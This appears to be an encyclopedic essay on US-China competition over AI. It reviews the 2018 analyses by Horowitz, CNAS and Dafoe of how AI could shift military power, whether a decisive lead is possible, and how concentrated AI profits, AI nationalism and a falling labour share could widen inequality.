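# Great-power competition over AI: effects on inequality and the military balance

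## The competition and the questions it raises

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort of states, above all the United States and China, to lead in developing and using AI. They compete partly for wealth, since the countries whose firms supply AI may earn much of the income from it, and partly for military strength. Governments began competing seriously in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 a few political scientists and security analysts argued that power could shift from some countries to others, inequality could grow, workers could lose their jobs, and the resulting unrest could make conflict between states more likely.

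### The competitors

In July 2018, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which identified the United States and China as the leaders in AI, for different reasons. The United States had the best universities, the leading academic researchers and companies such as Google with enormous amounts of data. China's state could gather data more systematically because it controlled the internet, and its private firms worked more closely with the armed forces.

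Russia lagged far behind in funding. CNAS put AI investment there at about 700 million roubles ($12.5 million), led by the Ministry of Defence rather than private firms. Indian start-ups raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017, while those in the United States and China raised billions. Israel and Singapore were small but well placed, because machines that replace labour are most useful to countries with plenty of capital and few people. The European Union's role was mainly economic. In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe counted its rulings against Apple and Google among governments' attempts to capture a share of AI profits and build up their own firms. On military matters, European states acted individually. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz pointed to a 2017 French defence review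 that called AI critical to keeping "operational superiority".

The ranking of the leading powers has not changed. In September, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reported that the United States and China were competing over models, chips and supply chains and courting partners in Southeast Asia, while also looking for ways to manage the risks together.

### AlphaGo, China's plan and Putin's remark

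In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the Chinese board game Go. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many for a computer to search. Hassabis (2026), of DeepMind, says in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo first learned from human games which moves were plausible, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, strengthening whatever won. He says that during the match it examined only the most promising lines. AlphaGo won four of the five games, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Hassabis gives the audience as over 200 million; Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives more than 280 million, most of them Chinese.

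CNAS called the match a "Sputnik moment" of sorts for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and reported that it made Chinese military leaders worry about AI in command and decision-making. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Quartz, citing the *New York Times*, reported that two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. That is thin evidence for the popular story that a board game started the race, and CNAS's account includes other causes. The Obama administration had published AI plans in 2016, which Beijing read as a sign of American progress, and China's Baidu had opened a deep-learning institute in 2013.

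DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and states that China must build a "first-mover advantage", a lasting gain from being first to develop or use a technology. The plan sets targets in three steps.

| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
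| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion in 2018) | over 10 trillion yuan |

The same document calls for civilian and military researchers to share their results, acknowledges that China lags in high-end chips and core algorithms, and lists changes in employment among the dangers of AI. It also predicts that AI will help the state keep order by detecting shifts in public mood early. In China, at least, one programme covered wealth, defence and domestic stability from the start.

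Six weeks later, on 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin gave the competition its slogan when he said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was speaking at an event for the start of the school year, which more than a million Russian schoolchildren were expected to watch online, according to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that he also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge with everyone. Most retellings omit this, and Horowitz and CNAS both quoted the line about ruling the world without the offer to share. Given what Russia was spending, the remark is better evidence of how leaders had begun to talk about AI than of any Russian bid for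 first place.

Eight years later, a Chinese advance alarmed the United States. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a large language model, and within days Chuck Schumer, then leader of the Democrats in the US Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared that reaction with the original one and asked how real the race was. By then AI had reached the top of the diplomatic agenda. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and he and Donald Trump were due to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in November. Dafoe had already drawn a lesson from 1957, that a government can end up in a race because voters think it is behind. American intelligence knew about the Soviet programme and the Eisenhower administration tried to play Sputnik down, yet within months public alarm had pushed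 the country into a new technology policy.

Dafoe defined a technology race by its large gains from being ahead of others, which tempt each competitor to give up safety, openness or accountability for speed. By that definition, competition over AI is not much of a race if a country that finishes a few months behind gets nearly the same benefits. There may also be several contests at once. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as pursuing different kinds of progress from their American rivals, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because Beijing wants it.

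### The texts of 2018

Most of the argument about how the competition will affect power and inequality originated in work published between May and August 2018.

Horowitz was a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania who had already developed adoption capacity theory. According to this theory, the money and organisational change that an innovation requires determine who adopts it and how power shifts. In May he applied the theory to AI in the *Texas National Security Review*. He considered only narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task such as recognising images.

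That March, CNAS had launched a task force on AI and national security, co-chaired by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence (CNAS 2018). Two reports followed in July. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), by Horowitz, Paul Scharre, Gregory Allen, Kara Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle, contains the argument that job losses could lead to unrest and nationalism, and then to conflict abroad. Scharre directed the think tank's technology and national security programme. *Strategic Competition*, by Horowitz, Elsa Kania and colleagues (2018), compared countries and examined what national power would consist of. Kania, who studied the Chinese military, had also helped translate the Chinese plan.

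Dafoe's agenda came last, on 27 August, from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It covers a much wider range of topics, from surveillance to world government, and concentrates on extreme risks. It is mostly a list of questions for other researchers, and Dafoe warned that parts of it were outside his expertise. He gave reasons and references for his claim that AI "seems very likely to increase inequality", but he had not measured the effect.

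These works agree on many points, but their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. Horowitz wrote or co-wrote all but one of them, and Dafoe recommended both Horowitz's article and the first CNAS report to his readers. The CNAS reports also offer advice to Washington, and their recommendations, from research funding to immigration, assume that American leadership is the goal.

CNAS and Horowitz were writing about much weaker AI systems. In 2018 the Pentagon was using AI to tag objects in drone video in Project Maven. CNAS noted that AI systems read poorly and lacked common sense, and that forged video still looked wrong to untrained viewers. Horowitz cited surveys in which half of AI researchers thought that a system could write a best-selling book by 2049. Progress since then has been fast. Hassabis says DeepMind's programs have predicted the structures of all 200 million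 proteins known to science and performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. As of December 2026, general models often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had gone unproved for generations.

Horowitz and CNAS set general AI aside. Their arguments about how armies adopt tools may also apply to it, but that would have to be shown. Dafoe considered stronger systems from the beginning.

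### The terms of the argument

The *balance of power* is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Technology can change it directly by making armed forces better at fighting. It can also change it more slowly through the economy, because, as Horowitz argued, no country keeps a leading military for long without the wealth to pay for it.

AI is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning that, like electricity, it has many uses across the economy and the armed forces. CNAS pointed out that electricity gave armies radar, which transformed warfare, and also electrical detonators, which merely replaced burning fuses. Arms negotiators therefore cannot count AI as they count warheads, and a general lead in AI may mean little until one knows what difference it makes to a particular task.

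*Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running it, so few organisations may be able to build one, but many can use it once they obtain a copy. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its inventors to other users, firms and countries, and the faster it happens, the more it reduces any first-mover advantage.

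*Displacement* means that workers lose jobs or tasks to machines, and it is easy to confuse losing tasks with losing jobs. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated, in figures quoted by CNAS, that nearly half of all current work tasks could be automated, but only about 5 percent of whole jobs. A worker who loses half her tasks may keep her job, do something else with the time, or find that her employer needs fewer people like her.

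The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers, as opposed to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and company shares. Suppose an economy earns 100 and workers receive 60. If automation raises income to 120 while total pay stays at 60, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent, even though wages have not fallen. Ownership of capital is more unequal than earning power, so Dafoe expected a falling labour share to widen inequality between people. He thought AI would probably widen inequality between countries too. The two can move in different directions, since a poor country can catch up with rich ones while the gap between its own citizens grows.

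### Four claims

The 2018 texts combine these ideas into one argument, with each step leading to the next. Each step could be wrong independently of the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

One claim is that competition over AI changes military power. Counts of chips, models and money measure each side's resources, but only wars, exercises and the internal records of armed forces can show whether those resources have become fighting strength. The history of earlier technologies gives some idea of how often the inventor stayed ahead. It is harder to show that competition caused a change in military power. CNAS expected companies to build the key technologies anyway, for profit. A shift in the military balance would therefore support the claim only to the extent that state action, such as military contracts, subsidies or export controls, helped cause it.

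AI could widen inequality even without great-power rivalry. Mathematical models can show the conditions under which it would, and data on pay, employment, the labour share and wealth can show whether it is doing so. Comparisons between workers more and less exposed to AI are more useful here than national totals. Dafoe relied partly on trends that were well under way by 2018, such as the growth of dominant "superstar" firms, so their continuation would not prove that AI was responsible.

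The next claim is that disruption at home makes states more nationalist. Testing it with election results, opinion surveys and experiments requires distinguishing between several possible reactions. Dafoe cited research in which Europeans with automatable jobs wanted more redistribution, and other work linking exposure to automation with votes for nationalist and radical-right parties. CNAS observed that Western politicians were blaming immigration, outsourcing and trade with China for economic decline, and hardly mentioned machines. People who lose out may want a more generous state, a more closed one, or both. A nationalist vote also does not necessarily lead to conflict with another country, so establishing that link requires evidence about foreign policy, which votes and surveys cannot provide.

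The remaining claim is that rivalry limits what governments do for the people who lose out. Dafoe asked whether the cost of retraining and redistribution would drive AI firms abroad and start a race to the bottom, with countries cutting taxes to keep them. Evidence of this would most likely appear in tax rates, budgets and laws. The strongest evidence would be a government that favoured some protection for workers and then dropped it because of a foreign competitor. Such cases are hard to identify, since a politician who never wanted the measure can cite competition with China as the reason for dropping it. Rivalry might also lead governments to do more for workers. CNAS thought that the countries to rise in the AI era would be those with "an effective plan for managing the societal disruption", and a government that believed this would have reason to look after displaced workers in order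 to strengthen the country.

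## How AI could shift military power

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz based his argument about military power on AI being a general-purpose technology, which he called an enabler. In 2018, people in the American defence community sometimes talked about AI as if it were a munition. Horowitz described three uses for it: it could steer drones and other machines without a pilot, interpret information such as video, and help commanders run an operation by turning large amounts of data into forecasts.

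An enabling technology such as AI has no fixed military effect. A pilot remotely flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone. A version that flew itself would look the same, because only the software would differ, and what it added to American strength would depend on how the air force used it. Horowitz therefore distinguished a new technology from a military innovation, meaning a significant change in how an armed force organises itself and fights. AI might make many military innovations possible, but in 2018 he thought no use of it yet counted as one.

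It is uncertain how much armed forces gain from AI, either directly or through the economy that pays for them. In 2025, Horowitz, who had served as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that it was unclear whether military returns rise in proportion to how advanced a country's AI is. A country could have the best models and get little military benefit from them.

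### Adoption capacity theory

Horowitz had developed adoption capacity theory for mature military innovations and had to adapt it to AI, which armed forces had barely begun to use. The theory's financial factors are the cost of each unit of hardware and whether the technology has a civilian market. Organisationally, an innovation is hard to adopt if it disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Applying the theory to AI means asking how AI would change fighting, who could reorganise to use it, and how fast it would spread.

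How a technology affects fighting depends partly on who has it. Machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them, but when both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. Horowitz expected AI to speed up combat and to let commanders coordinate far more machines than people could control. Since the Second World War, advanced militaries have bought fewer, better and more expensive weapons. Swarms of cheap, networked drones and sensors could make those weapons vulnerable, although he thought the best use of AI for some years might be to improve existing equipment.

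Reorganising a military is easy for some uses of AI and painful for others. Software that sorts drone footage faster threatens no one's career, but a force that replaced crewed aircraft with swarms would need new specialists and new promotion rules, and its pilots would lose status. Horowitz saw resistance to this kind of change in the US Navy's treatment of the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The navy declined to develop it into an armed aircraft and spent the money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed planes. Horowitz thought the leading military power was most at risk of such resistance, because its officers find it hard to see a need for change while they believe they are ahead.

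A technology spreads more slowly if it needs expensive hardware or has only military uses, and faster if there is commercial demand for it. By this reasoning, an innovation that is expensive but fits existing routines favours countries that are already rich and strong. One that requires a large reorganisation is more likely to change the ranking of military powers, because a wealthy force can buy the equipment and still fail to use it well.

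The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Horowitz acknowledged "a risk of tautology" in explanations based on military culture, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. An analyst can always explain a failure by saying that the capacity was missing. High spending on research, a young organisation and a broad view of its own task are visible beforehand, but they indicate a general openness to change and would not let an analyst predict which army will use AI best.

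### Two ways for military AI to spread

Horowitz did not claim to know how fast military AI would spread. He worked through two scenarios instead.

In one scenario, armed forces can use much the same AI as banks, shops and farms. Companies in many countries have commercial reasons to develop or copy it, researchers publish their methods, and firms give away tools, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015. Governments can draw on all of this. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow closely. If one country got ahead, its rivals would soon have systems about as good, so the advantage would again go to the side with more of them. Skill would also matter, as it did when Germany beat France in 1940 with the same kinds of equipment that France had.

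In the other scenario, the most useful military AI has no civilian market, or training it takes more compute than most countries can afford. Rivals have to steal it, get it from a friendly government, or work out how to build it from what they can observe. Leads last longer because some components are not for sale and some of the knowledge is secret. Serious competition narrows to the leading militaries, which Horowitz identified as those of the United States, China and Russia, and the gap between them and everyone else grows. The ranking among those three could still change if one of them had the technology but failed to reorganise its military to use it.

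Military AI could spread quickly for some tasks and slowly for others. Image recognition is the obvious candidate for fast spread. Tagging holiday photos is basically the same job as picking out vehicles in drone video, which the Pentagon wanted Project Maven to do. CNAS expected companies everywhere to have reason to develop image recognition programs. But a military version has to withstand jamming, hacking and deliberate deception, and it needs suitable training data. CNAS pointed out that a vast store of mobile phone data is useless for finding objects in satellite images.

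Battle management means coordinating many units, weapons and sensors during an operation, possibly faster than people could. Horowitz could think of few civilian equivalents, except perhaps a program that ran an entire factory. Rivals might need their own conceptual breakthroughs to match it, and CNAS thought a country could keep it from competitors for longer. It is also much harder for a military to adopt, because people who understand both operations and algorithms have to be put in positions of authority. If China's military developed such a system sooner, or was more willing to use it, power in the Asia-Pacific might shift, provided the system worked as intended.

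This contrast assumed that developers would write a separate program for each task. General models have weakened the contrast, because one commercial model can now interpret an image, write code and draft a plan. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the logic of the publicly released models on which those systems are built through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation would not give them the classified data, the connections to weapons and sensors, or the experience of the staff. The commercial model in a battle-management system may therefore spread quickly while the military parts do not.

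Horowitz gave two reasons for slow diffusion, exclusively military research and expensive compute. Only the second applies to the most advanced AI today, which is commercial but extremely expensive. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, Segal put private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. Federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Commercial demand on that scale should speed up diffusion, but the expense keeps most countries from building a leading model. The likely result is a mixture of the two scenarios, in which many armed forces can use good models but only a few countries have firms that can make the best ones.

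Horowitz believes recent wars have proved him right that numbers matter again in war. In the CFR interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he described an era of "precise mass", in which almost any country, and some armed groups, can produce accurate weapons cheaply. The Houthis in Yemen fired drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships in the Red Sea, and the US Navy shot them down with $2 million missiles, which cost 40 to 100 times as much. AI is only part of the explanation. Horowitz also credits commercial manufacturing and the spread of precision guidance, a technology about fifty years old, and he says of the most advanced models, "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons."

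### Who could gain

Besides Israel and Singapore, Horowitz expected AI to attract Australia, Canada and many European states, which are rich but often struggle to recruit soldiers. Mick Ryan, the general who then ran Australia's defence college, argued that AI and robotics together could make up for a small population. AI also appeals to democratic governments because it lets them put fewer soldiers at risk, and to autocrats who distrust their people because it lets them depend on fewer of them.

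How much the smaller countries gain depends on how widely military AI spreads. If commercial AI is good enough for military use, they can buy it or develop their own, and their wealth will matter more than their numbers. If the decisive systems need enormous amounts of compute, they will become customers of the United States or China and have to accept the conditions attached. Segal expects that middle powers will never catch up if AI models keep requiring colossal resources and also become able to improve themselves rapidly.

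Secure access to oil became an element of national power once armies ran on combustion engines. In 2018, CNAS proposed six possible elements of national power for an age of AI.

| Element | Why it could matter | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Deep learning performs best with large datasets | Unlike oil, data are not interchangeable, and each task needs its own kind |
| Talent | Skilled developers were scarce, and new PhDs could earn $300,000 to $500,000 or more | Supply depends on education and immigration policy |
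| Compute | Building original, cutting-edge systems takes a lot of it | Others can use systems that someone else has trained |
| Organisations ready to adopt AI | Good technology is of little use without a strategy and trained people | Existing institutions may resist the change |
| Public-private cooperation | Companies, more than governments, lead the research | In 2018 China was well ahead of the United States in this |
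| Willingness to act | Some governments will restrict AI to protect privacy or other values | CNAS left open how much power such restrictions would cost |

The list is a set of informed guesses, and CNAS did not weight its elements. Analysts can count researchers, chips and datasets, at least roughly. How much a country gains from them depends on its organisation, cooperation and willingness, which outsiders can seldom measure before a war.

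In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. China's Communist Party has firmer control over its technology firms, and Segal considers this stability a competitive advantage. It plausibly helps China get existing AI into its armed forces, but it is less clear that it helps China invent new AI. Horowitz recalled that the centralised Soviet defence industry was good at perfecting known technologies but poor at true innovation.

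### Why both scenarios produce a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to make itself safer lead others to feel threatened and respond in kind. Horowitz expected the major powers to face one however fast AI spread. If it spreads slowly, governments fear that a rival will gain an advantage they cannot copy in time, so they hurry to develop and deploy their own systems. If it spreads quickly, they have to keep improving their systems just to avoid falling behind.

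These pressures do not seem equally strong. A government that can copy a rival's advance within months loses little by waiting. In that case, the dilemma persists because governments do not know what their rivals have. A satellite can photograph an aircraft carrier under construction, but not the software in a drone. Horowitz expected governments to assume the worst about what they could not measure.

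American fears about China's AI may be mistaken. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compared them with the alarm of the late 1950s over a nonexistent Soviet missile lead, and argued that Americans misjudge what Beijing can do. Such a mistake could be dangerous because, as CNAS warned, governments that see large gains in being first may neglect safety and reliability, which makes accidents more likely.

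*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited, contains opposing views on whether a faster race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more dangerous. AGI is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Sarah Kreps thought the greatest danger lay in a long period when nobody knew how close a rival was to AGI, so a faster and more open race might make relations more stable. Miles Brundage considered the speed itself dangerous because competitors were already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which a government in a security dilemma is likely to give up first.

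Arms control is a poor remedy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, noted that military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors verifying a limit would have to examine both military and economic secrets. They suggested that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Rivals could then tell which systems were military, though not necessarily how good they were.

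Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argued that a state confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack is less likely to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to let a fast but fallible system make part of the decision. Horowitz acknowledged that there are no data yet to test this argument, because the integration of AI into nuclear forces is still at an early stage.

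### The dispute over a decisive lead

All of this assumes that a country that falls behind will have time to catch up. Some people think very advanced AI will remove that time. An AI that could improve itself might quickly surpass human abilities and give its owner scientific, economic and military advantages all at once, which the owner could then use to stop others from catching up. At a CFR event in July 2026, Sebastian Mallaby summed up this view as "game over" and said that people at Anthropic held it particularly strongly. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, that compute is the most important ingredient, and that democracies' main task is not to squander their large lead in compute. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

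In a one-paragraph discussion in 2018, Horowitz wrote that a race to build AGI first would be a distinct kind of contest only if winning locked in economic or military leadership, so that others could not build their own AGI or would gain little by doing so. He thought it unlikely that the development would be so discrete, or any country's lead so large, that the winner could consolidate its position before others caught up. He did not argue for this in detail.

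In "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", published in *Foreign Affairs*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) pointed out that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. They expected AI to improve steadily, like electricity and the combustion engine, which many inventors developed over decades and no country monopolised. They thought the best models of 2025 still had the main weaknesses of those from 2022, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. They concluded that the United States should treat the competition as "a marathon, not a sprint" and concentrate on putting AI to use. In his CFR interview, Horowitz added that the commercial rewards would keep rival companies investing, so a country that fell behind could recover.

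The point about weak models is much less convincing now, because general models completed proofs and software projects within about a year. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, might arrive as soon as 2027. The electricity comparison is also weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, since electricity could not design better generators. A technology that speeds up its own development could advance much more abruptly than Horowitz and Kahn's examples did.

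Faster progress does not by itself make a lead longer, however. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies that found the capabilities of the leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. If a follower travels the same path six months behind the leader, and capability doubles once a year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. With a doubling every four months the ratio is 2.8, and with one every month it would be 64. Self-improvement makes a six-month lead worth more, perhaps enormously more, but the leader still has only six months to exploit it.

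To extend that period, the leader would need more compute than its rival, better secrecy, or a way to obstruct the rival's work. The United States has more compute, with about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 against China's 15 percent, according to Segal. If AI systems do the research, compute can substitute for scientists, and this advantage should matter more than it did in 2018. Secrecy is much weaker. Schneider, discussing DeepSeek with Horowitz, put the delay in copying a leading model at about three months.

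In his better reply, made to Schneider, Horowitz distinguished a technical breakthrough from its adoption by a government. Armed forces take years to buy equipment and retrain people, so a lead of a few months could end before it changed the forces in the field. Weisiger (2025) similarly argued in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the military advantages of AGI are easy to overstate and that the gains from being first are smaller than they look. Horowitz's reply is strongest for weapons that must be manufactured and for the reorganisation of whole armies.

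AI could strengthen cyberattack quickly, because a tool that finds flaws in software can go straight to agencies whose staff already do that work. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A single model had briefly given one company a capability of obvious military value. Such an advantage may be short, because defenders can repair flaws once they learn of them, but it can be useful immediately.

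Horowitz's 2018 reply is only partly right. A sudden, large advantage is more plausible than he allowed, and he had little evidence for ruling it out. But it remains unproven that a country could gain an advantage nobody can ever overtake. The leader would have to turn a short technical lead into lasting control, and no country has done that with AI.

Nuclear weapons would make it even harder to turn a lead in AI into military dominance. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argued that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one blow. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from networks. Even a country with an overwhelming economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Horowitz's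 2026 article describes how AI could help track mobile missile launchers on land and submarines passing through narrow waters, which makes this conclusion look slightly less certain. Fearon's argument also does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, against which a large lead could matter a great deal.

A state might also attack because it expects a decisive lead, even if none is coming. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stressed that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Horowitz told Schneider that a pre-emptive strike would make sense only if AGI were a single threshold, coming second were worthless, and the attacker could see clearly what to hit and when. He thought all of this unlikely, and even slight doubts would give a leader good reason to wait rather than start a war with a nuclear power. Faster AI research makes a single threshold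 more believable without making a rival's progress easier to observe.

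## How economic rivalry could widen inequality and cause unrest

Dafoe feared that a few firms would earn most of the income from AI, that countries without such firms would try to build their own, and that governments might then cut taxes to keep AI companies just as displaced workers needed help. CNAS was more concerned with how those workers would react. Researchers can check the economic claims about costs, profits and income shares against accounts and statistics, but the claims about how governments and angry voters would respond are political conjectures, and in 2018 the evidence for them was much weaker.

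### Why a few firms might earn most of the profits

AI is expensive to develop but cheap to supply. If a company spends $1 billion building a model and $1 on each job the model does, the average cost per job is $11 for 100 million jobs and $2 for a billion. At the larger scale, the company can charge a price at which a smaller rival would lose money. In slides for a talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe gave this cost structure and the advantages of established firms as reasons AI industries might be natural global monopolies.

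Data could strengthen the leading firms further, because a better product attracts more customers, who generate more data, which improves the product. *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2017), a *New York Times* article by the Beijing venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, described the same cycle and added that successful firms attract the best talent. Dafoe pointed to Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping, and expected AI to bring many more products into such markets. A few firms would then form an oligopoly and capture most of the value from AI. Because such firms also cluster in places like Silicon Valley, the profits would go to a few countries.

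Later evidence supports the argument about costs. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and at that rate would pass $1 billion by 2027. A general model can serve many industries, so its developer can spread the cost over more customers than the maker of a specialised program could.

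These costs have not produced a monopoly in models. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had reduced the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding. The market seemed close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit.

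The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) shows the same pattern. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. Models that offered the best performance for their price usually kept that position for only a few months. The data circle also looks weaker than it did in 2018, because developers increasingly train models on data that other programs generate, so they can use compute to make up for some of the data they lack.

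Chips and cloud computing fit Dafoe's prediction much better. According to the OECD, in 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Cheap models may therefore benefit users and chip suppliers more than the firms that develop them. This could change if the weaker developers run out of money, or if the leaders' models become good enough at AI research to keep the leaders ahead. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow.

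### Why other countries fear exclusion

Dafoe wrote that countries without AI industries worried about being shut out of the most rewarding part of the global economy. He cited Steven Weber, who compared raw data to raw materials. A country might export its citizens' data and buy expensive products made with it, much as a mining country exports ore and imports machinery. In *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence ‘arms race’?*, Weber argues that governments are right to worry about such imbalances, but that one country's gain from data is not simply another's loss.

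Lee was far more pessimistic. He expected the United States and China to earn most of the money from AI and to be able to tax it to support their displaced workers. Other countries would also have displaced workers but would lack the AI firms to tax, and growing populations would make this worse in the developing world. Their governments would have to bargain with whichever of the two powers supplied most of their AI. Each country would in effect become its supplier's "economic dependent", receiving welfare subsidies in return for letting the supplier's companies go on profiting from its people.

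Lee's prediction leaves out the benefits to countries that import AI. They can use it to make their own firms more productive, and falling prices make this easier. Lee also did not discuss whether governments could tax foreign AI companies' sales within their borders. The OECD expects countries with weak AI industries to benefit from using the technology but to capture only a limited share of the profits from developing it. They would also depend on foreign suppliers that could raise prices or cut off access. These are good reasons for concern, but the dependence would be much less severe than Lee described.

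### AI nationalism and national champions

Dafoe thought these fears could lead to *AI nationalism*, in which governments devote large resources to keeping AI skills at home and supporting *national champions*, domestic firms that can compete with the world's leaders. He based this on strategic-trade theory. In most industries, a subsidy only makes goods cheaper at the taxpayer's expense. But if an industry has room for only a few very profitable firms, a subsidy that helps a domestic firm become one of them can bring home profits that would otherwise go abroad.

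He took the term from the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, whose June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* listed possible policies, from funding research and buying from domestic firms to blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies. Hogarth expected governments to move towards the more drastic measures. In 2016 Germany failed to prevent a Chinese company from buying Kuka, a maker of industrial robots, for €4.5 billion. In January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, a British laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and he thought political leaders might start considering whether to reverse such sales.

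A government can spend a lot on AI and still lose the benefits. Dafoe asked whether Canada, for example, could keep the returns on its investment or whether its researchers would end up in Silicon Valley. If several governments subsidise national champions in a market with room for only a few, most will lose their money. The strategic-trade argument for subsidies also depends on there being unusually high profits to compete for, and the price war among model developers has made those profits less certain.

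AI nationalism has also spread less widely than Dafoe's argument might suggest. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) found that many governments have AI strategies but most have not adopted nationalist policies. Those that have are mainly rich and already strong in AI, such as the United States, China and the European Union. Saudi Arabia is trying to join them, and announced a $40 billion investment in AI developers in 2024. Aaronson found that nationalist policies appear to help the countries that already have the largest technology firms. The countries that most fear exclusion may therefore be those that cannot afford such policies, while the leaders' policies widen the gap.

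### How a falling labour share raises inequality

Within a country, Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class jobs and the replacement jobs to pay less. He also thought the growth of superstar firms plausibly explained part of the fall in the labour share. Such firms earn large profits with few employees, so as they grow, a smaller share of national income goes to wages. CNAS noted that in 2017 Facebook had just over 25,000 employees and Ford had 202,000, even though Ford's workforce had shrunk to a fraction of its peak.

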